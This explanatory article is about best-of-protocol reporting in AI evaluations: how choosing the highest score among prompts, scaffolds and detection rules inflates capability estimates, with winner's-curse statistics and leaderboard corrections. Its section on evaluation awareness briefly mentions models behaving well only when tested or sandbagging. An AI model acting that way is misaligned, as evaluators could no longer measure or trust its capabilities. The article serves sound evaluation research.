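# Best-of-protocol reporting and the unequal inflation of AI capability estimates

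## What is best-of-protocol reporting?

Best-of-protocol reporting is the practice of measuring one capability of an AI model in several different ways and publishing the highest score. The capability might be writing working code, finding errors in a document, or telling a safety test apart from a real conversation. Developers, government institutes and academic groups run such evaluations, and the results influence decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Readers often see one number per capability, but that number depends on how the question is worded, what software the model runs in and what counts as a success. When an evaluator tries several combinations and keeps only the best score, it is hard to interpret without seeing the others.

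### The parts of a protocol

A protocol is one full way of measuring a capability. It consists of a prompt, a scaffold and a detection rule.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a prompt as the input that a model processes to produce an output. In an evaluation, the prompt contains the test item and the instructions around it. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) calls the fixed part an "instruction template", a string with placeholders where the evaluator inserts each item. Evaluators can word the same request in many different templates, and the task itself rarely determines which one to use.

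The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Access to a calculator is a simple example. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) covers four arrangements: a direct call, with one prompt and one answer; ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions such as a search; a multi-agent critic, in which additional copies of a model criticise a draft; and map-reduce, which splits the input into pieces and merges the partial answers. A scaffold also limits how much computation the model may use for an answer. Because the scaffold contributes to the result, published scores mix what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do, according to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026). GAIA is a benchmark of questions for AI assistants.

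The detection rule classifies a model's output or internal state as a success or a failure. It may be an exact string match, a set of software tests, a second model that grades the answer, or a threshold on some internal signal. A poor rule can spoil an otherwise sound measurement. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case in which the scaffold makes the decisions that matter for carrying out the task and the scorer checks only the form of the output, so the score provides little information about the model.

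### Twelve scores for one model

In this invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model notices when a report contradicts itself. She collects 100 reports with one planted contradiction each and writes three prompts. She runs every prompt in two scaffolds, a direct call and a loop in which the model can take notes and reread the report before answering. She scores the answers with two detection rules. The keyword rule counts an answer as a success if it contains "contradict" or "inconsistent". Under the grading rule, a second model checks whether the answer names two statements that conflict. Combining the three prompts, two scaffolds and two rules gives 12 protocols, each with its own score.

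| Prompt (invented data, % of reports) | Direct call, keyword rule | Direct call, grading rule | Loop, keyword rule | Loop, grading rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this report" | 12 | 9 | 18 | 15 |
| "Review this report" | 31 | 38 | 44 | 52 |
| "List any contradictions in this report" | 81 | 57 | 88 | 66 |

She writes in her paper that the model notices contradictions in 88% of reports, and she does not publish the other eleven scores.

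Best-of-protocol reporting does not require bad faith. Searching for a good protocol is a recognised part of evaluation called elicitation, which means work done after training to get the best performance a model can give. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists careful prompts, external tools and agent scaffolds among its techniques, and gives a safety reason for using them, which is to avoid underestimating what a model can do. Selection can also happen without being planned. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) uses the term "prompt hacking" for the selective reporting of a single favourable prompt, and points out that a developer may simply report whichever prompt worked best during development. *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* (2026) describes how this can happen gradually over a long research project, through small changes to the prompt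 that are checked against test items that were supposed to stay untouched. Publishing the final prompt is of limited help in detecting this. The essay prints two prompts for a planning task, one adjusted to raise the score and one to lower it, and a reader would struggle to tell from the wording which is which.

### What a published score can mean

A reader can take "88%" to mean that the model can reach this score under some protocol. If S(p) is the model's true score under protocol p, this claim is about the largest S(p) among the protocols tried. A reader can also take the number to describe how the model performs under a typical protocol, which is closer to the average of S(p) over a range of reasonable protocols. In the invented table, that average is about 43%.

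The remaining interpretation is a forecast that the model will do this under the reader's own protocol, which the evaluator may never have tried. Suppose a firm calls the model directly and instructs it to summarise the firm's reports. The closest entries in the table are 12 and 9. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) observes that evaluations often differ from real products in prompt, scaffold and computing budget, so the firm's situation is common.

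Mizrahi and colleagues drew part of this distinction, but only for prompts. They defined maximum performance as a model's score under its best instruction template and average performance as its mean score over all templates, and they matched each measure to a different user. A company building an application around one fixed template can search for the best template and use it, so it needs the maximum. A developer who wants to show how a new model handles varied wording should report the average. The same reasoning applies to scaffolds and detection rules. However, it does not cover readers who can neither adopt the winning protocol nor assume that their own is typical, and no single summary of the evaluator's scores is enough for them.

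*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that anyone drawing an inference from a benchmark score must explicitly state the conditions under which the inference is valid. By that standard, the 88% supports at most the possibility claim, and only on the assumptions that the detection rule counted real successes and that the winning protocol did not win partly by luck, an effect known as the winner's curse.

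### Many protocols and many attempts

Choosing among protocols differs from letting a model answer the same question many times and keeping its best answer, though the two are easy to confuse. If a model solves a programming task on 30% of independent attempts, it will solve the task at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83. This increase doesn't come from searching for a protocol that gives a higher score, because "make five attempts and keep any that passes the tests" is a single protocol. The evaluator can fix it in advance and apply it to every task, and a user who has the same tests can do the same.

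*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, keeps one ReAct-style scaffold and lets the model resubmit answers within larger compute budgets. In best-of-protocol reporting, the evaluator instead compares complete sets of scores from different protocols and reports only the best. Resubmissions are part of the procedure that produced the score, so an honest description of that procedure will mention them, but the discarded protocols are not part of any procedure a user would run.

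Choosing among protocols is harder to distinguish from choosing among attempts when the evaluator picks the best answer using an answer key that no user would have. The score then applies to a protocol that exists only in the laboratory. The fault is in how the attempts are selected, and it can arise with a single protocol.

### Capabilities whose presence is in dispute

For some capabilities, researchers disagree about what would count as having them. Situational awareness is the broadest of these. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) set three conditions for it. The model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, be able to recognise which of those stages it is in, and understand that both pieces of knowledge are about itself. They illustrate the last condition with an actor who has lost his memory and reads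 in a newspaper that a man with his name must take a daily medicine. He will not look for the medicine until he realises that he may be that man. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines situational awareness more loosely and includes the ability to act on such knowledge. Calling a model situationally aware does not imply that it is conscious. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness as a skill that comes in degrees and that behavioural tests can measure, and distinguishes it from awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

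Evaluation awareness is the part of situational awareness that concerns tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) define it as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, and separate it from the propensity to consider the question unprompted and act on the answer. The distinction matters for measurement because a model may sort transcripts well when asked but never raise the question on its own. Evaluators care about both because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test, or might deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging).

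Introspection here means a model's ability to report on its own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for such a report. It must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This dependence must be internal, so a model that infers its state from its own earlier output doesn't qualify. The model must also have registered the state before putting it into words, though Lindsey has only indirect evidence for this condition. The conditions are strict because language models learn from text full of people describing their thoughts, and can produce convincing descriptions that have no basis in their internal states.

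A coding task is simpler in this respect, because the evaluator runs the program against a set of tests and it passes or fails. The tests are also a detection rule, and an imperfect one. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that a rule may give consistent verdicts and still fail to capture the intended ability, and *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examines tasks that agents can pass by shortcuts. Still, writing programs that work is most of what people mean by being able to code, whereas a model's statement that it notices a strange thought is at best a sign of introspection, and someone has to decide when to believe it.

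Lindsey's main experiment shows how much such a decision involves. He adds a pattern of numbers that represents a concept, such as "dust", to the model's internal activity and asks whether the model detects an injected thought. A second model then grades the answer, which counts only if it says yes, names the right concept, reports the detection before mentioning the concept, and is coherent. An evaluator who dropped the order requirement would get a higher count but would also include answers in which the model noticed the odd word only after writing it.

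Li and colleagues show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. They know where each transcript came from, so they can mark each answer right or wrong. But they write that there is no well-defined ground truth for how aware the model is, so they treat the choice of questions as elicitation. For each model, they search all 21,699 sets of up to five questions from a pool of twenty and keep the set that performs best on a calibration sample. They also check this selection method on transcripts outside the sample.

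### Error rates, AUROC and probes

A detection rule can miss a capability that is present or report one that is absent, and a single success rate shows only one of these errors. The true positive rate is the share of cases where the capability is at work, or the signal is present, that the rule counts as successes. To measure the false positive rate, the evaluator applies the rule to negative controls, which are cases where the capability cannot be at work, and calculates the share it still counts as successes.

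In the invented example, the controls are 100 reports without any contradiction. Suppose that with the "list any contradictions" prompt in the loop, the keyword rule counts 70 of them as successes and the grading rule counts 4. The keyword rule counts so many because "I found no contradictions" contains the keyword. Subtracting false positives from true positives leaves 18 points for the published protocol (88 − 70) and 62 for the one that scored 66 (66 − 4), so the protocol with the highest score in the table provided some of the weakest evidence. Lindsey's experiment also has controls, trials in which he injects nothing, and he summarises each model by the same subtraction. He also injects concepts while asking unrelated yes-or-no questions, to check that the injection does not simply make the model more likely to say yes.

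Many detection rules produce a graded score, so the evaluator must choose how high a score has to be to count as a success. AUROC avoids that choice by measuring the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. If two test transcripts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two real conversations score 0.6 and 0.1, the test transcript scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

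The rule can also use the model's activations instead of its answers. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on those numbers, for example to separate test prompts from ordinary requests. Probes are usually linear, which means they compute a weighted sum of the activations and compare it with a threshold. If a probe sorts new inputs correctly, the activations carry some information that differs between the two groups.

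It is harder to tell which information a probe uses. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, warns that a probe may use any feature that correlates with the labels. Many test prompts are multiple-choice questions, while users write as they please, so the two differ in format as well as purpose. As a control, she rewrites real user requests in the format of a benchmark. A probe that tracked purpose would still classify them as ordinary requests.

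### The claim of unequal inflation

A capability is fragile if its measured level changes greatly with the protocol, and robust if it changes little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the evaluator runs a similar twelve-protocol search on a second capability, and that its scores average 77% with a maximum of 79%. Mizrahi and colleagues measure this difference, again for prompts alone, by saturation, which is one minus the gap between maximum and average performance. Applied to whole protocols, saturation is 0.98 for the second capability and 0.55 for noticing contradictions. Noticing contradictions, the fragile capability, looks stronger if the evaluator publishes maxima (88% against 79%), even though its average is much lower (43% against 77%).

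The claim is that, in general, taking the maximum over protocols inflates scores for fragile capabilities more than for robust ones. Inflation here means the gap between the published score and what a reader takes it to represent. A reader who takes the score only as a statement of what is possible may find little inflation in either case. A reader who takes it as typical, or as a forecast for their own use, may find a great deal for fragile capabilities and almost none for robust ones. Evaluation awareness and introspection are natural candidates for the fragile group, because the evaluator has so much freedom in choosing both the question and the scoring rule.

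## Why does the highest of several scores overstate performance?

Part of the inflation in a best-of-protocol score comes from luck and would remain even if every protocol were equally good. Each observed score contains some error because the test has a finite number of items and the model's outputs vary from run to run. An evaluator who keeps the highest score tends to keep a protocol whose error raised its score. The winner's curse is the expected gap between that protocol's observed score and its true score.

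### The expected maximum of noisy scores

The observed score of protocol p is X(p) = S(p) + e(p). The true score S(p) is the average the model would reach over an unlimited supply of similar items, and e(p) is sampling noise. The noise averages zero, so each X(p) is unbiased when taken alone.

Suppose two prompts both have a true score of 70%, but each test comes out at either 65% or 75% with equal probability. If the two errors are independent, there are four equally likely outcomes. The higher score is 65% only when both prompts come out low, and 75% in the other three cases. It therefore averages 72.5%, which is 2.5 points above the true score.

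The highest score tends to overstate performance whatever the shape of the noise, and even when the true scores differ. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let w be the protocol with the highest observed score X, and b the protocol with the highest true score S. Then X(w) ≥ X(b) and S(w) ≤ S(b), so X(w) − S(w) ≥ X(b) − S(b). The right-hand side is the noise in b's score, which averages zero because b was not chosen using the test results. The left-hand side is the error in the published score, so its average cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever another protocol has some chance of outscoring b on the test.

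The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for K equally good protocols with independent, normally distributed noise. If σ is the standard error of each score, then X(p) = S + σZ(p), where each Z(p) is a draw from a standard normal distribution. Taking the maximum leaves S and σ unchanged, so the highest observed score is S plus σ times the largest of the K draws. The expected excess is

c_K × σ,

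where c_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. Its value is 1.16 for 5 protocols, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. A single draw stays below one standard error 84% of the time, but 20 draws all stay below it only about 3% of the time (0.84²⁰). In a search over 20 equally good prompts, at least one will almost always look considerably better than it is.

Suppose an evaluator tests 20 such prompts on 100 items each, and the model's true accuracy is 70% under each prompt. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. On average, the highest score will exceed the true accuracy by 1.87 × 4.6 ≈ 8.6 points, so the evaluator will publish a score of nearly 79%.

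| Equally good prompts tried | Excess with 100 items | Excess with 500 items | Excess with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

The table shows the excess in percentage points, assuming a true accuracy of 70% and independent noise. The excess grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. The common approximation of c_K as √(2 ln K) is accurate only for large K. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that for four candidates it gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.03.

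The normal approximation also fails when scores are close to 100% and there are few items, because a score cannot exceed 100%. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, tested this with small image and medical classifiers. In three groups of eight classifiers, all more than 95% accurate, with eight test items per classifier, a normal model predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points. The actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4 points.

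A reader can use the formula only if the evaluator discloses K. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, made this complaint about hyperparameter tuning, in which researchers train a model under many settings and often report only the best run, without saying how many runs it took. They recommend using all the runs to estimate the best score that a reader with a smaller budget should expect from fewer trials.

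### Real gaps and shared items

The winner's curse is worst when the protocols are equally good. When one protocol is clearly better than the rest, it usually wins on merit, and its score is then an unbiased estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. When the true values are equal, the winner's estimate is expected to exceed its true value by 0.85 standard errors. The paper reported an excess of only 0.22 when neighbouring options were one standard error apart, but an error in the simulation made this figure too low. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) gives 0.54 at that spacing, 0.21 at two standard errors and 0.07 at three.

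For two protocols with normal noise, the winner's curse has an exact formula. If their true scores differ by d, and the difference between their observed scores has standard error s, the winner's curse is s × φ(d/s), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. It is 0.40 × s when the true scores are equal, and it falls quickly once d exceeds s. In the invented search over 12 protocols, the two highest scores were 88% and 81% on 100 reports. If these were also the true scores and the noise were independent, s would be about 5 points and the winner's curse about 0.8 points. Nearly all of the gap between the published 88% and the average of 43% would then come from real differences between the protocols.

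The formula also helps to explain why evaluators should test every prompt on the same items. Suppose the sample of items happens to be easy. Every prompt's score rises together, which does not change the winner, and the shared error averages zero over many possible samples. Only the part of the noise that differs between prompts can make one of them win by luck. If the errors of any two prompts have correlation ρ, this part has standard error σ√(1 − ρ), and the expected excess for K equally good prompts becomes

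c_K × σ × √(1 − ρ).

With 20 prompts, a correlation of 0.75 cuts the excess from 8.6 points to 4.3. Similar prompts raise the correlation further. Two instructions that differ by one word will often produce the same answer on nearly every item, so the second adds little chance of a higher score by luck. If the correlation were perfect, the two prompts from the earlier example would either both score 65% or both score 75%, and the higher score would average 70%.

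Viakhirev and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in eight configurations that combined two settings for output randomness, prompts with and without worked examples, and prompts with and without step-by-step reasoning. They then simulated many small evaluations by resampling items from the full results. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, they compared two ways of using 64 items. When they scored all eight configurations on the same 64 items, the highest score exceeded the true score of the best configuration by 3.09 points on average. The average excess rose to 18.87 points when they gave each configuration its own eight items.

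Much of the difference comes from the number of items per configuration. Going from 64 items to 8 multiplies the standard error by √8 ≈ 2.8, while the excess grew by a factor of 6.1, so sharing items accounts for the remaining factor of roughly two. Both excesses slightly understate the winner's curse, because Viakhirev and colleagues compare the winning score with the true score of the best configuration, which did not always win. Measured against the winner's own true score, the excess is about 3.5 points with shared items and 21.4 without.

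### From the optimizer's curse to inference on winners

The term "winner's curse" comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the value of the item. Smith and Winkler described the same problem in decision analysis, the formal comparison of options such as investment projects, and called it the optimizer's curse. An analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, a decision maker who follows this rule should expect the chosen option to be worth less than estimated. The problem requires only noisy estimates and a rule for choosing the largest, so it can occur without rival bidders.

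Their Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value before picking the highest. This pulls extreme estimates towards the expected range. Suppose an evaluator expects the true scores of her prompts to centre on 70%, with a spread equal to the standard error of her test. She would revise an observed 79% to 74.5%, halfway between 70% and 79%. If the prior is right, this removes the bias on average. Ben-Haim objects that an analyst may have no good basis for the probability distributions. This objection is especially strong for new AI capabilities, because evaluators often have little experience of how much scores vary between protocols.

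*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) developed a correction that needs no prior. Its main example is JOBSTART, a randomised trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States. Twelve sites showed small, statistically insignificant effects on earnings. At the thirteenth, in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The government then tried to replicate the San Jose programme at 12 other sites and found an average effect of −$1,135. In the paper's simulations of trials with similar data, the usual estimate for the site with the highest estimate was too high about 85% of the time, and a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

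The correction produces an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a confidence interval with the stated coverage. Its conditional form is based only on hypothetical repetitions of the trial in which the same site wins. A site can win only if its estimate exceeds the runner-up's, so the calculation replaces the normal distribution of the winner's estimate with one cut off below the runner-up's value. The correction can be large when the two estimates are close, because the cutoff removes much of the lower part of the distribution, but the cutoff has little effect when the winner is far ahead.

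The conditional method often gives very wide intervals. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid whose intervals only have to be reliable on average over whichever option wins. They applied both methods to the choice of neighbourhoods that might improve children's future incomes. For the selected neighbourhoods, the usual method estimated an average gain of 12.25 percentile points in adult income, with intervals averaging 1.13 points wide. The hybrid estimated a gain of 10.27 points, with intervals averaging 3.58 points, and the conditional method estimated 8.19, with intervals averaging 21.46.

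For JOBSTART, the results corrected for the winner's curse were close to the original estimate, so the curse alone could not explain the failed replication. Similarly, when an evaluator's best protocol fails on new data, luck may not be the full explanation, because the true score may be lower under the new conditions.

### The winner's curse on leaderboards

A public leaderboard is in effect a best-of search that many teams carry out together, and choosing its best entry is statistically the same as choosing the best protocol. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests AI systems on 500 software-engineering tasks, and each entry combines a model with a scaffold. In a February 2026 snapshot, three of the top seven entries used Claude 4.5 Opus in different scaffolds.

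Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate how much selection inflates the top scores on such leaderboards. Their method, RULER, starts from a table with one row per task and one column per entry. For SWE-bench Verified, they draw a random sample of 268 rows from the 500, with replacement, and rank the entries on those rows alone. They then measure how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all 500 tasks. They can observe this winner's curse directly because they treat the scores on the full table as the true scores. They average the excess over 5,000 samples and multiply by √(268/500) ≈ 0.73, since a full set of 500 tasks has less noise than a sample of 268.

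Drawing whole rows preserves the correlation between entries that succeed or fail on the same tasks. Drawing fewer than 500 rows helps because the observed gaps between nearly equal entries are partly luck, and an ordinary bootstrap with 500 rows would give them too much weight. The noise is larger relative to these gaps in smaller samples, so close competitors change places more often, as they would if someone repeated the whole benchmark with new tasks.

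In the snapshot, 173 entries competed and two tied for the lead at 79.2%. Subtracting the estimated inflation of 0.9 points lowers both to 78.3%. This inflation is small next to the 8.6 points in the worked example, but it is larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025.

Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place lowered the leader's score by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than one point on seven of them. The largest adjustment was on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, where 81 models were compared on only 50 tasks. A small test does not always produce a large adjustment. On the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the leader scored 98.25% on 114 tasks, and the adjustment was only 0.18 points because no other model was close.

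Xu and colleagues tested the method by randomly splitting each benchmark in half 200 times, ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. The winner's score on the first half differed from its score on the second by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 points after. The bias is smaller on the full leaderboards, because halving the number of tasks multiplies it by about 1.4. In a separate simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction reduced the winner's average excess from 1.41 to 0.21 points.

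The correction can also subtract too much. With two simulated models at 50% and 60% on 500 tasks, the better one nearly always scores higher, so the true bias is below 0.01 points, but RULER still subtracts about 0.18 points. A more serious limitation for best-of-protocol reporting is that the method accounts only for entries in the table. If a team privately tried 30 scaffolds and submitted the best, the other 29 are missing, and the adjustment to that team's score is too small.

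### Searches over many similar prompts

Automated prompt searches test the theory directly, because researchers can record every candidate prompt and rescore it on other items. Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting bank customers' questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round the model proposed four rewrites, and the system adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction on a selection set. The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items.

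In the first round, scores on 16 selection items overstated the improvement from the adopted rewrites by an average of 9.1 points. A model of the winner's curse that allows for correlated errors predicted 9.0. With 64 items, the average overstatement was 3.2 points and the prediction was 3.8. The predictions were less accurate for individual tasks, sometimes missing by several points.

Adopting a new prompt only when it beats the old one is a form of selection, even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang calculate that if a new prompt is truly worse by one standard error, the cases in which it appears better overstate its effect by about 1.5 standard errors on average. Reusing the same items over many rounds increases the overstatement. By the end of the runs, accuracy on held-out items was between 13 and 20 points below the score on the selection set when that set had 16 items. When it had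 256, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Testing candidates on the same items reduces the bias in a single comparison but doesn't stop bias from accumulating over rounds. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this accumulation with repeated data splits.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), an August preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines larger pools of up to 100 candidate prompts, using three text-classification tasks, two small models and between 20 and 200 test items. The bias reached 8.8 percentage points when the search chose among 100 prompts using 100 items from Subj, which involves separating subjective from objective sentences.

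The preprint also estimates how many independent prompts would have produced the same amount of selection. One estimate uses the correlations in the table of right and wrong answers, and the other works backwards from the observed selection gap. By both estimates, pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only about 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones. Prompts written by a language model added much less variety per prompt than handwritten prompts or paraphrases.

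Such a low number is plausible if the prompts produce very similar answers. By the formula above, 100 equally good prompts with a correlation of 0.9 have an expected excess of 2.51 × √0.1 ≈ 0.79 standard errors, slightly less than the 0.85 expected from three independent prompts. An evaluator who ignored the correlation would subtract 2.51 standard errors. With 100 items and a true accuracy of 70%, she would subtract 11.5 points to correct a bias of 3.6, leaving her score about 8 points too low. In the preprint's comparison of six reporting methods, correcting for the raw number of prompts overshot so far that it did worse than no correction. Correcting for the effective number matched or beat every other method on mean squared error.

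The preprint's figures are still hard to reconcile. The standard error of an accuracy on 100 items is at most 5 points, so under the simple formula 3.5 independent prompts should produce an excess of less than 5 points, well short of the preprint's 8.8. The effective number may be a poor summary of some searches, and evaluators should not apply a value from one pool of prompts to another. Evaluators who have kept the item-by-item results for every prompt can avoid the problem by resampling them, as RULER does for leaderboard entries, because those results already reflect the correlations between prompts.

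## Does taking the maximum inflate fragile capabilities more than robust ones?

The winner's curse explains only part of the gap between a best-of-protocol score and the score under a typical protocol. The rest comes from the protocol spread, meaning the differences between the protocols' true scores. Fragile capabilities have more spread than robust ones, so searching for the best protocol inflates the two kinds by different amounts and for different reasons.

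### Noise and spread in one formula

Suppose the true scores of the protocols an evaluator might try follow a normal distribution with average m and standard deviation s. The larger s is, the more fragile the capability. Testing each protocol on a finite set of items adds independent normal noise with standard error e, which the earlier formulas wrote as σ. The observed scores then vary around m with variance s² + e², and the highest of K scores exceeds m on average by

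c_K × √(s² + e²).

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, which halved a prompt's lead when spread and noise were equal, also shows how much of this excess is luck. In general, the expected real share of a lead is s² / (s² + e²). The same share applies to the winner, because the evaluator picked it from the observed scores alone. The excess therefore divides into two parts:

noise part = c_K × e² / √(s² + e²)

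spread part = c_K × s² / √(s² + e²)

The inflation due to noise is the winner's curse in the strict sense, and it disappears when the evaluator tests the winning protocol on new items. The inflation due to spread between protocols remains after retesting, because it reflects a real advantage of the winning protocol over the average one. It misleads only readers who take the score as typical or expect the same score from their own protocol.

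A larger s raises the spread part and lowers the noise part, because a clearly better protocol seldom needs luck to win.

### A robust and a fragile capability compared

This example uses invented numbers. An evaluator measures two capabilities with 10 protocols each, using 200 items. The model averages 50% on both, so e is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points. The spread s is 2 points for the robust capability and 15 for the fragile one.

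| | Robust (s = 2) | Fragile (s = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over protocols | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Expected highest score | 56.3 | 73.7 |
| Noise part of the excess | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Spread part of the excess | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Winner's expected score on new items | 51.5 | 72.5 |

If the evaluator publishes the maxima, the fragile capability appears 17 points stronger than the robust one, although the model is equally good at both under the average protocol. The fragile capability's total inflation over the typical protocol is almost four times as large as the robust one's, but its winner's curse is only about a quarter as large.

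Replication can therefore be misleading. Suppose a sceptical reader reruns the two winning protocols on 200 new items. The robust capability's score falls by nearly 5 points and the fragile one's by about 1, so the fragile result looks more trustworthy. The retest does show that luck contributed little to the fragile capability's 73.7%, but it doesn't show how either capability would score under another protocol. With a protocol drawn at random from the same pool, the expected score is 50% for both.

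Increasing the test from 200 to 2,000 items has a similarly uneven effect. The expected highest score falls from 56.3% to 53.5% for the robust capability, but only from 73.7% to 73.1% for the fragile one. The true score of the robust capability's highest-scoring protocol also rises slightly, from 51.5% to 52.7%, because less noise makes the best protocol easier to find.

Hu and Tang derived the same split for a model that rewrites its own instructions and checked it against data. They divided their held-out items into a small selection part and a larger part used to approximate true performance. They picked the best rewrite on the selection part and measured its lead over the average rewrite on both parts. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the predicted real share of the lead differed from the observed share by an average of 0.034 when they used the actual distribution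 of effects and 0.064 when they assumed a normal distribution. With 16 selection items, the real share ranged from 1% to 51% across settings.

An evaluator can estimate this share from her own search by taking the variance of the observed scores and subtracting the variance that noise alone would produce, which leaves an estimate of s². If ten protocols on 200 items have scores with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, the total variance is about 16.5, noise accounts for 12.5, and s is about 2. When Hu and Tang shrank the winners' measured leads this way, with 16 selection items, the average came within 0.6 points of the held-out value, compared with 5.0 points off without shrinkage. However, estimates from a single run were imprecise, and ten protocols are few for estimating a variance.

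Total inflation is larger for fragile capabilities almost by definition, because a larger spread lets the maximum exceed the average by more. The claim becomes empirical only when someone asserts that a particular capability, such as introspection, has a larger s than another, such as coding. It also requires the conditions of the calculation to hold at least roughly.

### When the difference shrinks or reverses

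The shape of the spread matters as well as its size. Suppose nine of ten protocols have a true score of 55%, and the tenth scores 5% because the model handles its output format poorly. The average is 50% and s is 15 points, as for the fragile capability in the table, but the best true score is only 5 points above the average. If instead nine protocols score 45% and one scores 95%, the average and s are unchanged, but the best true score is 45 points above the average.

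Skew can also reverse the result for the winner's curse. When nine protocols tie at 55%, the winner is random, and on 200 items its score is about 5.2 points too high, compared with 4.7 points for the robust capability. When one protocol scores 95% and the others 45%, the best one almost always wins and its score is almost unbiased.

Both shapes occur in practice. Hu and Tang found occasional catastrophic rewrites among otherwise similar candidates, which gave the distribution a long lower tail and made the normal formula overstate how much of a lead was real. Mizrahi and colleagues found the opposite shape on a task that asks for rhyming words. Two older models, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B, each scored 0.74 with their best instruction but averaged 0.17 and 0.15 over all instructions. Models of this generation scored close to zero on many paraphrases in that benchmark.

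Scores near 100% leave little room for inflation. If a model averages 96% on a capability, then however much the protocols differ, the highest score can exceed the average by at most 4 points, less than the 6.3 points that the robust capability in the table gains. When scores are near zero because every protocol in the search fails, s appears to be zero and the capability looks perfectly robust, even though an untried protocol might have raised the score a great deal.

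Correlation between protocols' scores can weaken or strengthen the asymmetry, depending on its source. Testing every protocol on the same items reduces the part of the excess that comes from noise. With an error correlation of 0.75, the robust capability's total excess falls from 6.3 to 4.1 points, while the fragile capability's barely changes, from 23.7 to 23.2, so the asymmetry grows. But if the evaluator tries ten close variants of one prompt, their true scores will also be similar, even for a fragile capability. If those true scores have a correlation of 0.9, the fragile capability's highest score exceeds the average of the ten by about 9 points instead of 24. That average may still be far from what other users would get, so a narrow search can make a fragile capability look robust without making the published score more typical.

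Evaluators also rarely try the same number of protocols for each capability. The expected excess is 8.7 points for the fragile capability with two protocols and 13.2 points for the robust one with 1,000. An evaluator who tuned her coding prompts for months and wrote two prompts for introspection could therefore inflate the coding score more. The opposite imbalance also seems likely, because researchers have more reason to keep searching when their first attempts to show a capability fail than when they succeed. If so, fragile capabilities would have both the larger spread and the larger K.

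The second half of the result may not hold when the fragile capability is measured on fewer items, and experiments on unusual capabilities may have far fewer than a standard benchmark. With 20 items instead of 200, the fragile capability's excess rises to 28.8 points, of which 10.3 are noise. Its winner's curse is then more than twice that of the robust capability measured on 200 items, so a small experiment on a fragile capability can have both a large spread and a large element of luck.

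### Searching over detection rules

So far, a higher true score has meant that the model does better under that protocol. Once the evaluator also searches over detection rules, a protocol can score higher because its rule counts more failures as successes. If the capability is at work in a share a of cases, and the rule has true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the expected score is

a × t + (1 − a) × f.

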